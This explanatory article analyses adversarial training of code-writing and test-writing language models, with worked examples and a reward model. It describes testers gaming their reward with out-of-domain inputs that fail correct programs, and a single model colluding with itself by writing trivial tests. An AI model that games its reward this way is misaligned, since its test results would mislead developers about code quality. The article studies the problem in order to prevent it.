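# Why test-writing models trained against code-writing models drift towards invalid inputs, and how to stop it

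## How a code-writing model and a test-writing model are trained against each other

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It suits programming because a computer can do the scoring by running the program on some inputs and comparing the results with the right ones. A unit test is one such check, made up of an input and the output a correct program should give. Good tests are scarce. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even carefully curated benchmarks usually have only three to five per problem, few enough that a wrong program can pass them all by coincidence.

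A second language model can make up the shortfall by writing tests, earning a reward whenever the first model's programs fail them. The first model is called the coder and the second the tester, though a single model can play both roles. As the coder improves, old tests stop catching its mistakes, so the tester has to find harder tests. The survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) classifies this as adversarial learning, along with generative adversarial networks. In those, one network produces fake data and another learns to tell it from real data, so each trains against a changing opponent.

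A programming problem specifies which inputs a program may receive, and a correct program may crash or return nonsense on any other input. A test-writing model that is rewarded when programs fail can therefore earn reward without finding a bug. Whether it does depends on the details of the training loop, in particular which program runs which test and which model's reward the result affects.

### One training step

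Code-A1 is the easiest system to follow because its coder and tester are two separate models. Code-A1 trains both on 9,688 hard problems, each with a solution it treats as correct.

Each training step starts with a batch of 256 problems. For each problem, the coder samples eight programs by answering the same prompt eight times with some randomness in its choice of words. For each program, the tester receives the problem and the program, labelled "Buggy Code", and samples eight sets of tests. Five tests from each set are counted, so a single problem can yield 64 sets and 320 tests. Each test is one line of Python that calls the function with specific arguments and states the expected return value.

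The next step happens in a sandbox, an isolated environment where untrusted code can run without doing damage, here with a ten-second limit. A script first runs every call on the trusted solution and discards duplicates and calls that raise an error. Where the tester predicted the wrong value, the script replaces it with the value the trusted solution returned. The remaining tests then run against the coder's program, along with older tests on the same problem that earlier programs failed.

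The coder's reward is its program's pass rate. The tester's reward has two parts: a validity reward for tests that are valid when run on the trusted solution, and an adversarial reward that rises as the coder's program fails more tests. The training software then updates both models and moves on to the next batch. The run takes 111 steps.

Code-A1 and most of its relatives use an update rule called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each answer only with the other answers that the model gave to the same prompt, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's "advantage". It then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, in limited steps and with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage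 Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, give the formula. If answer *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, and the rewards in its group have the mean *r̄* and the standard deviation *s*, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Suppose that one of eight test sets gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the advantage is about +2.6 for the first test set and about −0.4 for each of the others. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. An answer therefore becomes more likely if it scores better than the others in its group, even if it isn't good in absolute terms. The formula uses only the rewards, so a test set that scored by breaking the problem's rules gets the same +2.6 as one that found a real bug, unless an earlier step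 in the loop stopped it from scoring.

The coder and the tester can be trained in turns rather than at the same time, as in UTRL, the system Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) describe in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They track the share of the coder's programs that at least one accepted test catches. In the first round of tester training, this share rose by only about 0.02 before levelling off after some 50 steps. They then trained the coder against the tester, and the share fell from 0.626 to 0.375. A second round of tester training raised it to 0.447, and a third added little. Training against the tester worked almost as well for the coder as training on the dataset's own high-quality tests. It solved 15.3% of the evaluation problems at the first attempt, compared with 15.9% for the same model trained on those tests.

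### Preconditions, and an example

A problem might ask a program to return the k-th smallest element of a list of numbers, where k is between 1 and the length of the list. This limit on k is a precondition, a condition that the problem statement places on inputs. The input domain is the set of inputs that meet every precondition. Inputs in this set are in-domain, and all others are out-of-domain. No list has a zeroth smallest element, so the problem has no right answer for the out-of-domain input k = 0, and a program that crashes on it is as correct as one that returns the largest number.

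A reference solution is a program that the people running the training take to be correct. They use it to compute or check expected outputs, the values that tests demand. For the k-th smallest element let the reference be `sorted(nums)[k-1]`, which sorts the list and picks out one position (Python counts positions from zero, hence the minus one). Suppose that the coder has written three other programs:

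- Program A is `heapq.nsmallest(k, nums)[-1]`. It collects the k smallest elements and returns the last of them. It is correct.
- Program B is `sorted(set(nums))[k-1]`. Turning the list into a set removes repeated values, so B goes wrong on lists with duplicates.
- Program C is the reference with a guard in front that raises a `ValueError` when k is out of range. It is correct.

Here is what the four programs do on three inputs.

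| Program | T1: `[2, 2, 5]`, k = 2 (in-domain) | T2: `[4, 1, 7]`, k = 0 (out-of-domain) | T3: `[4, 1, 7]`, k = 4 (out-of-domain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 7 | error |
| A (correct) | 2 | error | 7 |
| B (wrong on duplicates) | 5 | 7 | error |
| C (correct) | 2 | error | error |

T1 works as a test should, failing only B, the faulty program. T2 does the reverse, passing B and failing the two correct programs, A and C. It sets k = 0, so the reference looks up position −1, which in Python means the last element, and returns 7, as does B. A tries to read the last element of an empty list and crashes, and C's guard raises its error. On T3, the reference and B both try to read past the end of the list, while A collects all three elements and returns 7.

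Much of the literature defines "valid" in a way that allows out-of-domain inputs. Lee and colleagues call a test case functionally valid if the ground-truth code, their name for the reference, passes it. In Code-A1, a test is valid if the call runs on the reference without error, appears only once in its set, and comes with the right predicted answer. T2 with an expected output of 7 is valid by either definition. "Reference-consistent" is a more accurate term for such tests, because the reference runs and passes them but their inputs may still be out-of-domain. Xu and colleagues call the same property "sound". Soundness doesn't guarantee that generated inputs satisfy the problem's constraints, so their mathematical analysis has to assume this separately.

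*LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), treats agreement with a reference as a practical proxy, useful when no other legal implementations are available. It also separates a test's input from its oracle, the part that judges the result. This distinction helps here because either part can be wrong on its own. A test can pair a legal input with a wrong expected output, or an illegal input with whatever the reference returned. In the second case, the oracle looks fine and the fault is in the input.

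### Six systems and how they differ

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains only the tester, against an unchanged OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini. It samples programs from that model and keeps those that pass the tester's latest test but fail the human-written ones, so the tester always gets programs with bugs it has just missed. *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) uses no expected outputs and counts a program as failing only if it crashes or runs out of time or memory.

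The sixth system is CURE, from *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In the table, "dataset tests" are the tests that come with the training problems, and TCS (Test Cases Scaling) is Xu and colleagues' system.

| System | Models | Tester sees the code? | Expected outputs | What the coder learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, Wang and colleagues | one in both roles | no | tester writes them; no reference | dataset tests only |
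| UTRL, Lee and colleagues | two | no | tester writes them; reference checks | tester's tests |
| ATGen, Li and colleagues | two, only the tester learns | yes | tester writes them; reference checks | nothing |
| Code-A1, Wang and colleagues | two | yes | tester writes them; reference corrects | tester's tests, new and old |
| ACE, Huang and colleagues | one, with a separate adapter per role | no | none | dataset tests, plus not crashing on the tester's inputs |
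| TCS, Xu and colleagues | one in both roles | yes | tester writes them; reference checks | dataset tests only |

(An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that training adjusts while the rest of the model stays fixed. ACE also departs from GRPO: it fine-tunes the coder on selected programs and the tester on tests labelled desirable or undesirable.)

Code-A1 argues for using two models because a single model that sees the code it tests can collude with itself. It writes trivial tests that its own programs pass, and the reward it gains as coder makes up for what it loses as tester. Code-A1 concludes that a single model must not see the code it tests. TCS does use one model in both roles and shows it the code, but the generated tests have no effect on the coder's reward, so the model gains nothing as coder by writing easy tests. The collusion argument seems to apply to single-model systems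 in which the generated tests affect the coder's reward, and to have much less force elsewhere.

Letting the tester see the code appears to help. Code-A1 hid the code from the tester in an ablation on its smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), and the coder's score on the benchmark HumanEval+ fell from 72.7% to 68.7%. Seeing the code should also make illegal crashes easier to find. A tester that can read program C can see from the guard that k = 0 will raise an error. This is an inference from how the setup works, and the ablation did not test it.

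If the expected outputs come from a reference that has to run every test, T3 is removed because the reference crashes on it, but T2 stays. Without expected outputs, T2 is only an input on which A and C crash and B doesn't.

### CURE, where programs judge the tests

CURE has no reference solution, so it needs another way to judge whether a test is good. For each problem, the model writes *n* programs and *m* tests, and the sandbox runs every program on those tests and the dataset tests, producing a grid of passes and failures. A program counts as correct if it passes all the dataset tests, and the coder's reward is the number of dataset tests its program passes.

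The tester's reward comes from the rest of the grid. If all the correct programs pass a generated test, the test earns one point for each incorrect program that fails it. If even one correct program fails the test, it loses one point for each incorrect program that passes it. Wang and colleagues chose this reward because simply rewarding a test whenever the correct programs pass it would encourage trivial tests that nearly every program passes.

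We can apply the rule to programs A, B and C, assuming that the dataset tests include a list with duplicates, so that B counts as incorrect. T1 with an expected output of 2 scores +1, since A and C pass and B fails. For T2, the tester has to choose an expected output. If it chooses 7, A and C fail, B passes, and the test scores −1. T3 with an expected output of 7 scores 0, because C fails it and B doesn't pass it. A weak but valid test that all three programs pass also scores 0. The out-of-domain inputs therefore gain no reward here, but T3 scores no lower than the weak valid test.

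The disagreement between two correct programs protects CURE in this example, but the coder may not supply such a pair. Suppose that both correct programs in the sample are copies of `sorted(nums)[k-1]`, and that B is the incorrect one. Given the list `[2, 5, 5]` and the illegal value k = −1, both correct copies return 5 and B returns 2. A tester that writes 5 as the expected output earns +1, the same as for T1.

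The theory behind the reward leaves no room for this kind of test. Wang and colleagues want a correct program to pass more of the generated tests than an incorrect one does, and they show that with enough tests this becomes all but certain if and only if

$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00} > 0$$

where *p*ᵤ is the chance that a generated test is correct, *p*₀₁ the chance that an incorrect program passes a correct test, and *p*₀₀ the chance that it passes an incorrect test. If 80% of tests are correct, and incorrect programs pass half of the correct tests and a tenth of the incorrect ones, μ is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.38. The larger μ is, the fewer tests it takes. The derivation assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. T3 with an expected output of 7 fits neither description, since A passes it, C fails it, and both programs are correct.

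Starting from general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, CURE reportedly improves the accuracy of generated code by 5.3%, and by 9.0% when the model writes several programs and keeps the one that passes the most of its own tests. The abstract of the conference version, *CURE*, correctly stresses that training uses no ground-truth code, but Liang and colleagues point out that training still depends on reference supervision. The dataset's tests determine which programs count as correct, and those programs are then used to determine the test writer's reward.

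## Why inputs that break the problem's rules earn the tester more

Correct programs for finding the k-th smallest element must give the same answer on valid inputs, but they can behave differently on invalid ones such as k = 0. One may return a number and another may crash, depending on details of their code that have nothing to do with the problem.

A tester that is rewarded when programs fail earns reward from this disagreement as well as from bugs. The sandbox records only whether a program returned the expected output, so a correct program that crashes on the illegal input k = 0 leaves the same record as a faulty program that crashes on a legal input.

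Suppose the tester's reward is the share of programs A, B and C that fail. T1, the legal list with a repeated value, fails only B and earns 1/3. T2, which sets k = 0 and expects 7, fails A and C and earns 2/3. The tester earns twice as much for the test that fails both correct programs and passes the faulty one. Adding a validity reward doesn't change the order, because the reference produces the expected output on both tests. If validity makes up half of the total reward, T1 earns 0.67 and T2 earns 0.83.

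The share of faulty programs also limits what an in-domain test can earn, but not what an out-of-domain test can. Leaving aside timeouts and problems with several right answers, only faulty programs can fail an in-domain test whose expected output is right. One program in three is faulty here, so no such test can earn more than 1/3. If the coder fixes B by no longer turning the list into a set, B becomes identical to the reference. T1 and every other in-domain test then earn nothing, while T2 still earns 2/3.

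### A break-even model

A simple model, original to this reference, shows when out-of-domain inputs pay better. It has four quantities:

- *p* is the share of the coder's programs that fail an in-domain test.
- *q* is the share that fail an out-of-domain test, once the test has got past the checks.
- *a* is the false-accept rate, the share of out-of-domain inputs that the checks let through.
- *w* is the weight on the validity reward, which leaves 1 − *w* for the adversarial reward.

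The checks accept every in-domain test, and a rejected test earns 0. The average pay for the two kinds of test is then

$$R_{\text{in}} = w + (1-w)\,p \qquad\qquad R_{\text{out}} = a\,\bigl(w + (1-w)\,q\bigr)$$

If *w* = 0.5, *a* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, the average reward for out-of-domain tests is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.72, including the one in ten that earns nothing. If the coder's programs fail 10% of the time on in-domain tests, the average reward for those tests is 0.55. The programs would have to fail 44% of the time for it to reach 0.72.

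Setting the two expressions equal gives this break-even point in general:

$$p^{*} = a\,q - (1-a)\,\frac{w}{1-w}$$

Out-of-domain tests earn more reward whenever *p* is below *p*\*. The first term represents the failures they cause when the checks accept them, and the second represents the validity reward they lose when the checks reject them. The table gives the break-even point for several false-accept rates and weights, with *q* = 0.6. "Never" means in-domain tests earn more reward even if no program fails them.

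| False-accept rate | w = 0.15 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.12 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | never | never |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | never | never |

The first two validity weights come from real systems. UTRL (Lee et al.) uses 0.15 and Code-A1 (Wang et al.) uses 0.5. ATGen (Li et al.) also weights correct outputs and successful attacks equally. The values of *a* and *q* are guesses.

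If the reward gives validity a heavy weight, invalid inputs earn the tester less than valid ones unless the checks miss a large share of them, but the tester also gains little from finding hard tests. If the weight is light, invalid inputs earn more even when the checks catch 70% of them, as long as the coder's programs fail fewer than 6% of valid tests.

### Why the pull grows as the coder improves

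Training the coder lowers *p* but doesn't directly lower *q*. In the model with *w* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6, the reward for in-domain tests falls towards 0.5 as *p* approaches zero. Out-of-domain tests then get a higher reward whenever *a* exceeds 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The same check can therefore be good enough early in training and too weak later.

UTRL's catch rate fell from 0.626 to 0.375 after the coder trained, which is direct evidence that *p* falls. Those figures are for whole sets of tests, so a single test presumably catches fewer programs.

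As the coder improves, even a tester that never changed would produce a growing share of false failures. Suppose one test in ten is out-of-domain, with *a* and *q* at 0.9 and 0.6 as before. When 40% of programs fail an in-domain test, about 13% of recorded failures are false. When only 5% of programs fail, the share rises to about 55%, because the number of false failures is the same but there are far fewer real ones. A tester trained on these failures would then be learning mostly from false ones.

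The update rule adds to this because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap between rewards. Suppose a tester writes eight single tests for a program that has no bugs. Seven are legal and earn 0.5 each for validity. The eighth uses an illegal input on which the program fails, and it earns 1. Its advantage is +2.6, and would be the same if it had earned only 0.51. If all eight tests had been legal, they would have earned equal rewards and taught the tester nothing. So when the coder is good, a single illegal input can supply the whole learning signal for a problem.

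Another rule in Code-A1 probably also favours invalid inputs. The tester writes eight sets of tests for each of the coder's eight programs, which makes eight groups, but the update uses only the group whose rewards vary most. Wang and colleagues do this to balance computing time between the two models and to favour informative examples. Rewards vary more in a group where one set scored through an invalid input and the rest found nothing than in a group where no set scored, so the rule would tend to pick the first group. Wang and colleagues did not examine this effect.

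### What the model leaves out

The model scores one test at a time, but real testers write sets, and how a system combines the rewards for a set matters a great deal. UTRL has the tester write twelve tests. The reward is 0.85 times the share of programs that at least one accepted test catches, plus 0.15 times the share of tests that the reference passes. Suppose the coder is so good that no legal test catches any of its programs. Twelve correct legal tests then earn 0.15. If the tester replaces one of them with an illegal input that would fail 60% of the programs, the set earns 0.66 when the check accepts the test and 0.1375 when it doesn't. The tester risks 0.0125 to gain 0.51, so the swap raises its average reward if the check accepts at least 2.4% of such tests.

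In Code-A1, by contrast, the adversarial reward depends on the average pass rate over a set of five tests, so one illegal input can raise it only a little. Under the same assumptions, the tester gains from illegal inputs only if the checks accept more than 62.5% of such tests, the same threshold as for a single test. Once a problem has a record of earlier failures, Code-A1 compares the pass rate on new tests with the pass rate on old ones and halves the difference, which raises the threshold to about 77%. The two systems' weights explain part of the contrast with UTRL, but most of it comes from UTRL's "at least one" rule, under which a program can fail because of a single accepted test.

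The model also treats *q* as constant. In practice the coder may learn to copy the reference's behaviour on illegal inputs, which would lower *q*, or to add guards that raise errors, which would raise *q* wherever the reference returns a value. Variety among the coder's programs matters too, because if all of them are copies of `sorted(nums)[k-1]`, none fails T2.

Finally, the model leaves out the effort of finding an input, so it probably understates the pull towards invalid inputs. Setting k to 0 takes no insight, while exposing a bug in a nearly correct program may take a lot of reasoning. On the other hand, the tester starts as an ordinary language model, which presumably writes mostly legal tests, and GRPO can reinforce an illegal input only if the tester writes one. The penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the tester also slows any drift, although both UTRL and Code-A1 give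 it a weight of only 0.001. Some systems could also give rejected tests a negative reward.

### Seeing the code

How reading the coder's program affects a tester's likelihood of drifting depends on whether the program has a bug. If it does, reading the code makes the bug easier to find, which raises *p*. It also makes illegal crashes easier to find, which raises *q*, so the tester could become more or less likely to drift.

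If the program is correct, there is no bug to find, and reading the code can raise only *q*. Program C's guard shows which values of k raise an error, so a tester that reads it can choose an input that is certain to fail C, which makes *q* 1. With *a* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.5, the illegal input earns a reward of 0.9. An in-domain test would earn as much only if 80% of programs failed it. Code-A1 presents every program to the tester as "Buggy Code", including the correct ones, so the tester has no indication that it should stop looking for a bug.

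Seeing the coder's program helps the tester less with passing the checks. An illegal input passes a reference check only if the reference returns a value for it, and the tester can't see the reference. The tester can tell from C's guard that C fails on a three-element list when k = 0 or k = 4, but not that the reference returns 7 for k = 0 and crashes for k = 4.

### Asking for edge cases

The prompts direct testers towards the edge of the input domain. Lee and colleagues tell UTRL's tester to think about inputs that expose "extreme or subtle edge cases". Wang and colleagues ask for complex inputs, such as boundary values and inputs that trigger rare branches.

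This is sensible advice, because programs often go wrong at boundaries. For a list of three numbers, the valid boundary values k = 1 and k = 3 are both good tests, but the invalid values k = 0 and k = 4 are just one step further out and much more likely to cause a crash. Neither prompt includes an instruction to stay within the limits in the problem statement. UTRL's prompt requires test cases to be "functionally correct", which a model could interpret as including those limits, but the wording is mostly about the expected output.

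Code-A1's prompt may even encourage illegal inputs. It directs the tester to find places where the code is too simple for the problem and lists "missing constraints" as an example. The reference and programs A and B never check that k is in range, and they don't need to if the problem guarantees that it is. But a model following this instruction could easily mistake the lack of a check for a missing constraint, and k = 0 is the obvious way to exploit it.

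In the model, prompts like these mainly affect how often the tester tries an out-of-domain input. If it writes one in every thousand tests, few groups will contain one, and GRPO will have little to reinforce. If it writes one in every twenty, most of Code-A1's groups will contain one, since each program gets eight sets of five tests, or 40 in total.

### Having to predict the output

Illegal inputs are harder for a tester that must state the expected output. The tester can work out the answer for T1 from the problem statement, but the statement doesn't define an answer for T2, so the tester has to guess what a program it can't see will return.

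We can add this to the model by multiplying the reward for each kind of input by the chance that the tester predicts its output correctly, assuming a wrong prediction earns nothing. The comparison then depends on the ratio between the two chances. With *w* = 0.5, *a* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, and a coder that passes every in-domain test, illegal inputs earn the tester more only if it is at least 69% as accurate on them as on legal ones. If it is half as accurate on illegal inputs, legal ones earn it more however good the coder gets.

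This protection is uneven, because the reference's behaviour on an illegal input is sometimes easy to guess. If a problem asks for the sum of a non-empty list, most programs return 0 for an empty one, and a tester could predict this without seeing the code. But most of the coder's programs will return 0 too, so few of them will fail the test. The tester gains more from inputs where the reference does something predictable and the coder's programs do something else, such as raising an error from a guard.

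Li and colleagues measured how requiring correct outputs changes a tester's behaviour. They trained versions of ATGen's tester without the adversarial loop and varied only the reward. One version was rewarded for correct outputs and, separately, for any input on which the buggy program disagreed with the reference, even if the tester predicted the wrong output. Another was rewarded only when the two programs disagreed and the tester predicted the correct output.

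| Reward | Correct outputs | Inputs that expose the program | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs, plus any exposing input | 44.67% | 62.56% | 30.07% |
| Only when both hold | 67.72% | 47.53% | 29.74% |

Rewarding exposing inputs whether or not the predicted output was correct raised their share by 15 percentage points, but barely increased the share of usable tests. With this reward, 32% of tests had an exposing input but a wrong output, compared with 18% with the other reward (the second-to-last column minus the last).

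Li and colleagues explain this by saying that inputs that find bugs are often corner cases, whose outputs are hard to predict. That is plausible, but out-of-domain inputs would produce the same pattern, because they also make programs disagree with the reference and their outputs are even harder to predict. The experiment didn't check whether inputs met the preconditions, so it can't separate the two explanations. It does show that a tester's choice of inputs depends strongly on whether it has to get the output right.

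In a second ATGen experiment, Li and colleagues let the system make up to 30 attempts, instead of 10, to find faulty programs that pass the tester's latest test. The share of these hard programs in training rose from 17.1% to 23.7%. The share of the tester's inputs that exposed faults rose slightly, from 47.96% to 49.94%, while the share of its outputs that were correct fell from 74.09% to 70.69%. Harder programs seem to push the tester towards inputs whose answers it can't work out, although the changes are small and the illegal share of those inputs is again unknown.

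Code-A1 softens the penalty for a wrong prediction. The test loses its validity reward, but the system fills in the reference's output and keeps the test, so it can still earn adversarial reward. With a set of five tests and no earlier failures on record, a wrong prediction loses 0.1 in reward, while an illegal input that fails 60% of programs earns 0.06. Guessing therefore still loses more reward than it earns on average, but only slightly more. When Wang and colleagues removed output prediction, the tester's accuracy at writing complete tests fell from 27.05% to 11.18%.

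### False alarms in older test generators

Software engineers had a version of this problem long before language models wrote tests. Since the early 2000s, researchers have built tools that automatically generate calls to a program's methods and report any that crash. Like a tester rewarded for failures, these tools look for crashes but can't distinguish legal inputs from illegal ones.

Gross, Fraser and Zeller (2012), in *Exploring Realistic Program Behavior*, measured how often the reported failures were real. They ran Randoop, a tool that combines method calls at random, for 15 minutes on each of five Java programs: an address book, a calculator, and programs for presentations, spreadsheets and word processing. They examined all 181 failures that Randoop reported and found that no user action could have caused any of them. The failures came from 25 distinct issues. Four of these were misuses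 of Java's own library, such as calling methods in the wrong order, and the rest were misuses of the programs' own classes.

The address book alone accounted for 112 failures, all with the same cause. One of the failing tests from Randoop made 88 calls, which Gross and colleagues cut down to five lines. The test creates two address books and bases a new category in the second on a category from the first, which raises an error. The real application only ever has one address book. Its programmers relied on this without writing it down, so Randoop could not detect that the test broke a rule.

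Gross and colleagues also built EXSYST, a tool that tests a program by operating its windows and buttons, and it found six real bugs in the five programs. One was in the same address book, which crashes if the user presses "Apply" when no contact is selected. A program has to cope with anything its users can do, so every input at this level is in-domain and every crash is a bug. A reward for failures therefore rewards only the discovery of real faults. Gross and colleagues argue that Randoop could have found the same errors with enough time, but that they would have been buried among thousands of false alarms.

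They also expected the problem to get worse as software improved, because "real defects are fixed while false failures remain". In the calculation above, false failures likewise rise from 13% to 55% of the total as the coder gets better. Gross and colleagues argued that any tool that generates tests at the method level would have the same problem unless the program states its preconditions, but they tested only Randoop. The sample was only five small programs, and Randoop has found real errors in other software, so the 100% rate is not typical.

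Other researchers also treated violated preconditions as a central difficulty. *JCrasher*, an earlier tool that calls Java methods with random arguments of the right type, uses rules of thumb to decide whether a crash comes from a bug in the program or from invalid arguments. It needs them because Java methods don't declare their preconditions in a form a tool could check. *Which Generated Test Failures Are Fault Revealing?* (Kim, Cheung and Kim, 2018) names violations of implicit preconditions as the main reason for false alarms from tools like Randoop. Its method infers likely preconditions and uses them to rank failures, so that programmers can look at the most credible first.

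This history supports the first half of the incentive argument, that a search for crashes can turn up many illegal inputs when nothing excludes them. It is weaker evidence about training, because Randoop doesn't learn from its false alarms, whereas reinforcement learning would make the rewarded ones more frequent. On the other hand, programming problems usually state their preconditions in the text, which a language model can read and Randoop couldn't. It would take experiments to find out how these two differences balance.

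### What the published figures count

UTRL, ATGen and Code-A1 report how often tests agree with a reference and how often they make programs fail. None of the papers counts out-of-domain inputs, so these rates can't show whether the testers drift, or how far.

The closest evidence comes from UTRL, in which Lee and colleagues trained three testers for 50 steps each with different rewards. When the whole reward was for validity, 64.3% of the tests agreed with the reference. The share was 57.2% when validity made up 15% of the reward, and 49.7% when the tester earned reward only for catching programs. So more tests disagreed with the reference when the reward gave more weight to catching programs, as the incentive argument implies. But many of those tests may have had legal inputs and miscalculated outputs, and some of the tests that agreed may have had illegal inputs like T2. The share of out-of-domain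 inputs could therefore have risen faster than these figures suggest, or not at all.

Wang and colleagues give one example in which the tester improved without using invalid inputs. They show the tests that Code-A1's tester wrote before and after training for a problem that asks for every distinct set of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program mishandled repeated values. Before training, the tester wrote generic tests that missed the bug. Afterwards it wrote lists full of repeats, such as `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]`, which exposed it. All eight of the later tests use legal inputs. However, this problem accepts any list of integers and any integer target, so a tester could hardly break its rules without passing in something other than integers. A problem with a limit like the one on k would better test whether the tester keeps to legal inputs.

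## Rewarding crashes without expected outputs

ACE's tester writes inputs without expected outputs, so a program passes a test whenever it finishes, whatever answer it gives. The tester doesn't have to predict what a hidden reference solution will return on an illegal input, as it would in UTRL or Code-A1. ACE also doesn't run a reference solution to remove inputs such as k = 4.

Huang and colleagues chose this design because they think that as the coder improves, tests with expected outputs become less useful and mostly confirm that correct programs are correct. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) distinguishes test generation, which aims for valid tests that separate good programs from bad ones, from fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to make it fail. By these definitions, ACE trains a test generator to pursue the goal of fuzzing.

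### The execution table

For each training problem, the coder writes 16 programs and the tester, which doesn't see them, writes 16 inputs. The sandbox runs every program on every input, 256 runs in all, and records which programs crash on which inputs. It also runs the programs on the dataset's own tests, which do have expected outputs. ACE uses the resulting table to choose programs for the coder to learn from and to label inputs for the tester.

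A program qualifies if it passes at least 80% of the dataset tests and survives at least 30% of the tester's inputs. ACE ranks the qualifying programs by a weighted score, keeps at most two of the 16, and fine-tunes the coder to reproduce them. The weight is 0.6. If it applies to the dataset tests, as seems likely, a program that passes a share *g* of them and survives a share *s* of the tester's inputs scores

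$$0.6\,g + 0.4\,s$$

Among qualifying programs, *g* can range only from 0.8 to 1, which changes the score by at most 0.12. The survival rate *s* can range from 0.3 to 1, which changes it by up to 0.28. The tester's inputs therefore have more influence on the ranking than the dataset tests, despite their smaller weight.

Suppose program B, which mishandles duplicates, passes 90% of the dataset tests, and the correct program C passes all of them. B crashes on one of T1, T2 and T3, and C crashes on two. B scores 0.81 and C scores 0.73, so the faulty program ranks higher.

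### Which inputs count as good

ACE labels an input desirable if some programs fail on it and others don't, and undesirable if none fail. The table gives the labels for the three inputs from the running example and two new ones, T4 and T5.

| Input | In-domain? | A (correct) | B (wrong on duplicates) | C (correct) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: `[2, 2, 5]`, k = 2 | yes | survives | survives | survives | undesirable |
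| T2: `[4, 1, 7]`, k = 0 | no | crashes | survives | crashes | desirable |
| T3: `[4, 1, 7]`, k = 4 | no | survives | crashes | crashes | desirable |
| T4: `[2, 2, 5]`, k = 3 | yes | survives | crashes | survives | desirable |
| T5: `[]`, k = 1 | no | crashes | crashes | crashes | discarded or undesirable |

T1 exposes B's bug only to someone who knows the right answer, because B returns 5 instead of 2 without crashing. ACE therefore trains the tester away from this input. On T4, the same bug makes B crash, because B removes the repeated 2, which leaves two elements, and then tries to read a third. So a tester that looks only for crashes can still find some real bugs with legal inputs, but many bugs never make the program crash on any legal input.

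The labels don't depend on how many programs fail, so an input that crashes one program in 16 is as desirable as one that crashes 15. This removes one advantage that illegal inputs have under a reward based on the share of failing programs, where T2 earns twice as much as T1. The important factor in ACE is how often an input splits the programs at all.

A legal input can split the 16 programs fairly often, making some crash but not others. If each program has an independent 5% chance of crashing on it, at least one will crash 56% of the time. If each has a 1% chance, this falls to 15%. An illegal input on which each program has a 60% chance of crashing splits them almost every time. The gap between legal and illegal inputs therefore grows as the coder improves and crashes less on legal ones, as in the break-even model.

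Real programs don't fail independently, because the coder often writes the same solution many times. If all 16 programs are copies of `sorted(nums)[k-1]`, they all run without crashing on k = 0 and all crash on k = 4, and neither input is desirable. ACE is most at risk of rewarding invalid inputs when the coder writes correct programs in several different styles.

### Training the tester on the labels

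ACE trains the tester with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes desirable answers more probable and undesirable ones less probable, relative to a fixed copy of the model. Each answer needs only its own label, so KTO doesn't require pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt (*KTO*, 2024).

When all the tests in a group earn the same reward, GRPO gets no training signal from them, but KTO still can. If all 16 inputs for a problem are legal and no program crashes, ACE labels all of them undesirable and trains the tester to make them less likely. Once the coder is good enough that no legal input crashes its programs, only illegal inputs can be labelled desirable.

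On the other hand, KTO doesn't automatically amplify a rare success. If one input in 16 succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage 15 times as large as the disadvantage of each failure. ACE weights desirable and undesirable examples equally, so a lone illegal success counts for no more than a single failure. *KTO* recommends adjusting the weights when one kind of example is rarer. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, each desirable example would get 10 to 15 times the weight of an undesirable one. If ACE followed this advice, the tester would learn faster from rare crashes, including those caused by illegal inputs.

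KTO might also seem to offer some protection against wrong labels. *KTO* argues that the method tends to ignore examples that look too hard to learn, which may be mislabelled. An example's influence on training is proportional to

$$\sigma(1-\sigma), \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r - z_0)}}$$

for a desirable example. Here *r* is the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the fixed copy, *z*₀ is a baseline for how far the whole model has moved, and β is a constant that controls how quickly the influence fades. It is greatest when *r* equals *z*₀, which is where training starts if the model begins as the fixed copy. With the recommended default of β = 0.1, the influence falls to a tenth of its maximum only when *r* is about 36 below the baseline. If the baseline is zero, the answer has become several quadrillion times less likely.

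Long answers can reach such ratios because small changes in probability at each word multiply. But something has to lower the answer's probability first, and the label "desirable" raises it. The argument about noise works best for scattered mistakes that the other labels contradict. If inputs like k = 0 are regularly labelled desirable, the tester can learn them as a pattern.

### The filters

Huang and colleagues observed that inputs on which every program fails tend to be invalid, as T5 is. They describe discarding such inputs in the text, but Algorithm 1 as printed labels them undesirable. If ACE discards T5, the tester gets no signal to avoid similar inputs. If ACE labels T5 undesirable, the tester learns to avoid it, but also learns to avoid legal inputs so demanding that all 16 programs run out of time. T2 and T3 stay desirable in both versions because at least one program runs on each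 without failing.

The paper also mentions removing tests that violate the specification, but doesn't describe the check. How exposed ACE is to illegal inputs depends heavily on this check. A reliable one would remove T2, T3 and T5 and leave T4 as the only desirable input in the table. A check of only the input's layout would accept all three, since they contain a list and an integer as the problem requires.

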